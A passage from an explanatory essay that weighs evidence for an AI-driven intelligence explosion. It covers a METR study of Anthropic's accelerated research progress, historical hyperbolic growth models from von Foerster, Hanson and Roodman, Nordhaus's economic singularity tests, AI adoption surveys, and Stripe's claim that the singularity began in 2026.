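By the same arithmetic, for software research to go from twice to four times its old speed with a fixed amount of computing power, the staff would have to become 64 times as fast as they were without AI.

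### Reactions and Naam's argument

The report surprised some close followers of the subject. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's lowest plausible figure is at the top of that range, so he had to revise his estimate substantially. Mowshowitz was not surprised and asked why so many others were, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for months. Their surprise is understandable, because METR had no products to sell, while people had good reason to discount what a company said about its own products.

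The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought that the acceleration is visible only if one counts unreleased models, and that AI companies also run their models with far more computing power than the public can afford. If he is right, anyone who tracks AI progress through released products will notice an acceleration late.

This is a problem for part of Naam's case. In the spring, he published a chart that showed Mythos close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Marcus used it to argue that people were panicking over very little. Naam's September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, went further. It argued that the loop in which AI improves AI was too weak to produce such an explosion, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

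METR's study counters the claim that no acceleration is visible. Anthropic's index has risen much faster than its earlier trend, and the faster rise is clearest in models that were not on Naam's chart. Naam could reply that this is one company's version of the index and that nobody outside the company can check the newest scores.

The index covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't refute Naam's argument that progress on these doesn't carry over to the messy work that researchers actually do. METR acknowledged that it was less certain what the acceleration meant for broader and vaguer tasks. Both sets of data could be correct, with OpenAI's agents stuck on real research while Anthropic's models improve on the index twice as fast as before.

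METR's evidence is also indirect on the strength of the loop. If people using AI have doubled the pace of progress, the loop has had an effect that diminishing returns have not yet cancelled out. But Naam's argument requires only that the loop fade, so that each gain in AI ability leads to a smaller gain in research than the one before. METR reported no sign of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic removed much of the analysis, so Naam can't check whether it should change his mind.

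The study seems to make Naam's position harder to defend, mostly because he now has to explain where the extra progress came from. Refuting him would require evidence of faster progress on open-ended research, as judged by people who don't work for the company.

### Acceleration and explosion

Anthropic's present pace of progress, 1.9 times the old rate, falls well short of an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. What took two years at the old rate now takes a little over twelve months, and would take about ten weeks if progress were ten times as fast as before.

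Whether the speed-up keeps growing matters more than its size. The next table uses the earlier invented index, which gained 15 points a year. In one case, AI doubles the pace once, perhaps because it has made coding very fast and other parts of research now limit progress. In the other, each year's better models double the pace again.

| Year | Points gained at the old pace | Points gained if AI doubles the pace once | Points gained if the pace doubles every year |
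|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 120 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 240 |

The last two columns are identical in the first year, and METR has only one year of data. By the fourth year they differ by a factor of eight. A company that followed the third column would be a much faster version of today's Anthropic, while one that followed the last column would make as much progress in a single year as it used to make in sixteen.

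The pace would keep rising without outside help only if the loop's strength were above 1. The acceleration at Anthropic that year doesn't show whether the loop is that strong, because the company was also adding computing power. Nobody knows how much of the acceleration would have happened if its chips and staff had stayed the same.

A second year of data would help more than a better estimate of the first. If Anthropic's index gains about as much by October 2027 as it did over the past year, AI has made research faster but is not continuing to speed it up. If the index gains twice as much, the feedback loop between AI and AI research is getting stronger. An unchanged gain could also mean that Anthropic had slowed down on purpose, as Amodei asked the whole industry to do in September, so METR would need to see the company's effort as well as its progress.

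## Tests against economic history and current data

Kurzweil and Vinge predicted a transformation of human life in general, which should eventually show up in measured output and productivity, whereas a company's models can improve twice as fast without anyone outside the AI industry noticing. Economists have fairly good records of world output for about two centuries and rough estimates for thousands of years before that.

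### The doomsday of November 2026

The 1960 population forecast that Thorstad cited as a warning came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In exponential growth, the percentage growth rate stays the same however large the population becomes. They assumed instead that the rate rises with population, because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature. If the rate is proportional to the population, the population follows a hyperbola:

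population = K ÷ (T − t)

Here t is the current date, T is the date at which the population becomes infinite, and K is a constant. The population doubles each time half of the time remaining until T passes. The best fit put T, which they called doomsday, on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues observed in October 2026 that the world population was still finite.

The next table compares their fitted curve with the actual population, in billions.

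| Date | Fitted curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Mid-2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Mid-2020 | 29 | 7.8 |
| November 2025 | 179 | 8.2 |

The forecast looked good for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 world population was still ahead of it, as the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby reported in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online analysis of the formula, dates population's departure from the curve to around 2000.

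The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). By 1990 the curve required growth of 2.7% a year, but the population was growing by less than 2%. Anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the theory was doing well more than twenty years after it had stopped working.

It stopped working because fertility fell. For most of history, better farming and tools mainly allowed more people to survive. In the last century, women in most of the world began having fewer children as living standards rose. Von Foerster and his colleagues had suggested that people could avoid doomsday by limiting families to slightly more than two children, which is close to today's world average.

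### Growth in steps or along one curve

Falling fertility ended the acceleration in population, but not necessarily in output, because richer people can produce more even if their numbers don't grow. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

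Robin Hanson explains this history as three periods of steady exponential growth, or "modes", each much faster than the one before. He identified them in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) by fitting a formula to estimates of world output over two million years. If the next jump in the growth rate were as large as earlier ones, the economy would double every week or two.

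| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |
| Possible next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Uncertain |

Hanson tried several ways of dating the next mode. If each mode ends after the economy has grown by about as much as in earlier modes, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote the paper. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120. He tested the method using only data up to 1900. This gave nearly the right growth rate for industry, a doubling every 6.4 years, but a transition in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is less reliable about dates than about growth rates.

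Even Hanson's growth rate for industry now looks doubtful. He put the doubling time at 6.3 years, but output was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He explained the difference by saying the world was halfway through a slow transition. Growth should therefore have sped up since then, but on Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode also depends on only two or three earlier jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains.

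David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fit one accelerating curve to the whole of economic history. In standard growth theory, doubling workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. The larger output then funds more of every input, including research, so in Roodman's example output grows from 1 to 4 to 36 in two generations. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate set outside the economy.

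Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the model, since a plague or a lucky invention can change the timing by centuries. He fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC. On his preferred estimate, an economy that is twice as large grows about 46% faster. He then simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019. In these simulations, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

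The model's date is two years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but the agreement is a coincidence, because the model contains no information about computers. Including different years changes the date to 2041 or 2060, and applying the same method to population gives 2175.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, because new inventions take time to spread and the energy available on Earth is limited. When he included natural resources that growth uses up in his model, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow enormously or shrink. He considers AI the most plausible cause of enormous growth.

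Growth since 1960 has also been well below what his model implies. Without the random shocks, his curve gives growth of about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% now, compared with actual growth of about 3%. Slow growth doesn't refute the forecast, though, because the date depends on the current size of the economy. After seven years of 3% growth, the same curve puts the explosion at about 2051, four years later than before, and the date could keep receding for decades.

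The steady growth of the last fifty years is therefore normal inside one of Hanson's modes and gives little indication of when the next mode will begin. It is an anomaly on Roodman's curve, and the longer it lasts, the less likely it is that the curve still applies.

A third reading of economic history is less favorable to both the researchers' forecasts and popular singularity predictions. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, rather than exponentially. If it goes from 100 to 102 this year, it goes to 104 next year, so the percentage growth rate slowly falls. The yearly amount has increased only occasionally, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. AI might cause another such increase, but Philippon's history gives no reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

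### Nordhaus's six tests

Curves fitted to total output can't show whether computers are causing an acceleration. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel Prize, looked for more specific signs. He described an economy that produces goods with labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar equipment. If information capital improves quickly and can easily replace labour, it gradually takes over production. It can also produce more of itself, so growth keeps speeding up.

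In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth remains unremarkable for decades and then becomes explosive after about seventy years. Nordhaus counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, which is close to the 20–30% that Open Philanthropy gives as Cotra's economic definition of transformative AI.

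| What an approaching singularity predicts | What US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1, possibly above or below | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Failed |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
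| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, especially software and other intellectual property | Passed |
| Unmeasured gains from computers raise productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Failed |

Even the two tests that supported a singularity imply that it is far away. In the simulation, growth exceeds 20% once owners of capital receive about 80% of all income, a share they would reach around 2100 at the recent pace. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

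Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could cause an acceleration by spending a growing share of their money on whatever improves fastest. Since 1929, Americans have instead spent a slightly smaller share on goods whose prices fall quickly, which has reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post, *Failed Singularity Model*, counted four of the six predictions as rejected in the first version of Nordhaus's study. Nordhaus later reclassified the results as three failures, one ambiguous case and two passes, and published the study in an economics journal (Nordhaus 2021). *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the published version, summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

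These tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by about 2015, when most of the data end, but much weaker evidence about AI. Hanson noticed that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes, so the model leaves out Good's feedback loop. With that loop, the quiet period could be much shorter than seventy years, and extending the 2000 to 2015 trend in capital's share of income as a straight line would be unreliable.

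Some of the tests would also respond to AI sooner than others. Information capital rises as soon as a company buys chips for a data centre, even if the chips never prove useful, while productivity rises only when somebody produces more with them. Chief executives have already said that they expect a transformation, and a pass on the investment test alone would only confirm that their companies expect one.

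### Adoption outside the laboratories

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think economic change will stay slow even if AI keeps improving. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. People, companies and laws change slowly, so adoption takes much longer than invention. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, for example, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and train workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become important in the way electricity was, and to take a similar length of time.

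Data from 2026 fit this fairly well. On the same Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, half of firms would use it by early 2031. In August, McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on profits was still 37%.

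These surveys can show how many firms use AI but not how much work it does. A bakery that asks a chatbot to write one advertisement might count as a user, as would a bank that has automated half its paperwork. The effect on profits is more relevant, though competition could force firms to pass the gains on to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

The effects should appear early in software, since programmers adopted AI before most other workers. According to Stripe's annual letter, cited by SaaStr, a website for software companies, 60% more apps appeared than a year earlier. In a study MIT Sloan described in September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

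The gain shrinks at every step towards the customer, because people have to decide what to build, then test and support it, and users have limited time for new apps. Counting apps or lines of code would therefore greatly exaggerate the economic effect of AI. Download figures, however, might miss valuable software that companies write for their own use.

Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't prevent a fast takeoff inside a laboratory. An AI company's researchers can be the first to use its new models, without having to persuade a hospital board or wait for a regulator, and its staff are unusually willing to change how they work. Li and colleagues report that in mid-August, OpenAI measured 3.1 days of AI agents' working time for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. At about the same time, nearly four-fifths of American firms weren't using AI.

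Li and colleagues warn that the OpenAI figure measures the agents' activity, not how much research they achieve. But METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is compatible with normal economic statistics. A few thousand researchers could become ten times as productive without visibly affecting world output until their work reached customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such progress may be of little use outside the laboratory. Developers of self-driving cars needed years of experience on real roads, which they could not have gained by running more copies of a model in a data centre. This is a good argument against expecting an immediate economic transformation, but it doesn't rule out rapid improvement at AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers. Low economic growth in 2026 is therefore evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed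 the world, but very weak evidence about whether AI research will accelerate in 2027. Christiano's test, which depends on world output doubling, has the same limitation if the takeoff starts inside a company.

### Stripe's singularity

Stripe, an online payments company, thinks its own figures already show the break. In August 2026 it told investors that the singularity had begun on 1 January. Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, explain that Stripe meant a major turning point in long-term trends. Stripe called the word "fuzzy and perhaps overworked" in its letter, according to Kahn. The main reason it gave was a sharp rise in new companies, as Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports.

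The figures are impressive:

- Stripe's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41% higher than a year earlier.
- New sign-ups rose 50%, the largest increase it had ever recorded.
- The number of companies incorporated through Atlas, its service for starting a business, more than doubled.
- The median business that joined in 2026 earned 50% more than the median business from the 2025 group had at the same stage.

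The last figure is less convincing evidence of a break in January. SaaStr, citing Stripe's previous annual letter, reports that businesses that joined in 2025 were also growing about 50% faster than those that joined in 2024. The two measures may differ slightly, but similar gains two years in a row look more like a continuing trend than a turning point.

Stripe's customers are also unusual. They include 88% of the companies on *Forbes*' list of 50 leading AI businesses, and the share of Stripe's revenue from AI and cryptocurrency companies more than doubled in a year. The AI boom would therefore raise Stripe's figures even if most of the economy hadn't changed. Stripe handled $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, equivalent to about 1.6% of world GDP, and Atlas created a quarter of new Delaware corporations. The sample is large, but it consists mostly of the kind of firm that adopts new technology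 first. Some of the growth could also come from businesses that would otherwise have used a competitor.

Records from outside the company suggest that Stripe's growth didn't come only from taking competitors' customers. Marginal Revolution's *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026) uses state filings, which show 2.9 million new American businesses from January to May, the most ever for those months. The filings confirm the growth but don't support Stripe's starting date of 1 January, because the latest surge began about a year earlier and formation had already jumped in 2020, when the pandemic changed how people worked and shopped.

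The Nasdaq Economic Institute analyzed Census data and found that formation of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while formation of larger firms was roughly flat, according to Kahn. The institute attributes the rise to AI agents doing work that founders would once have hired people to do. That is plausible, especially for software companies, but people who lose their jobs and start freelancing also create one-person firms, and the data don't show how much of the rise comes from each group.

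Stripe's data could show a change in how people start online businesses months before that change affected GDP. The data can't show that AI is improving itself, and they aren't good evidence that the whole economy is accelerating. National data on revenue per one-person firm would be more informative. If agents let one founder do the work of ten employees, that figure should rise even among the many firms that don't use Stripe. It should stay flat or fall if most of the new firms are freelancers looking for work.
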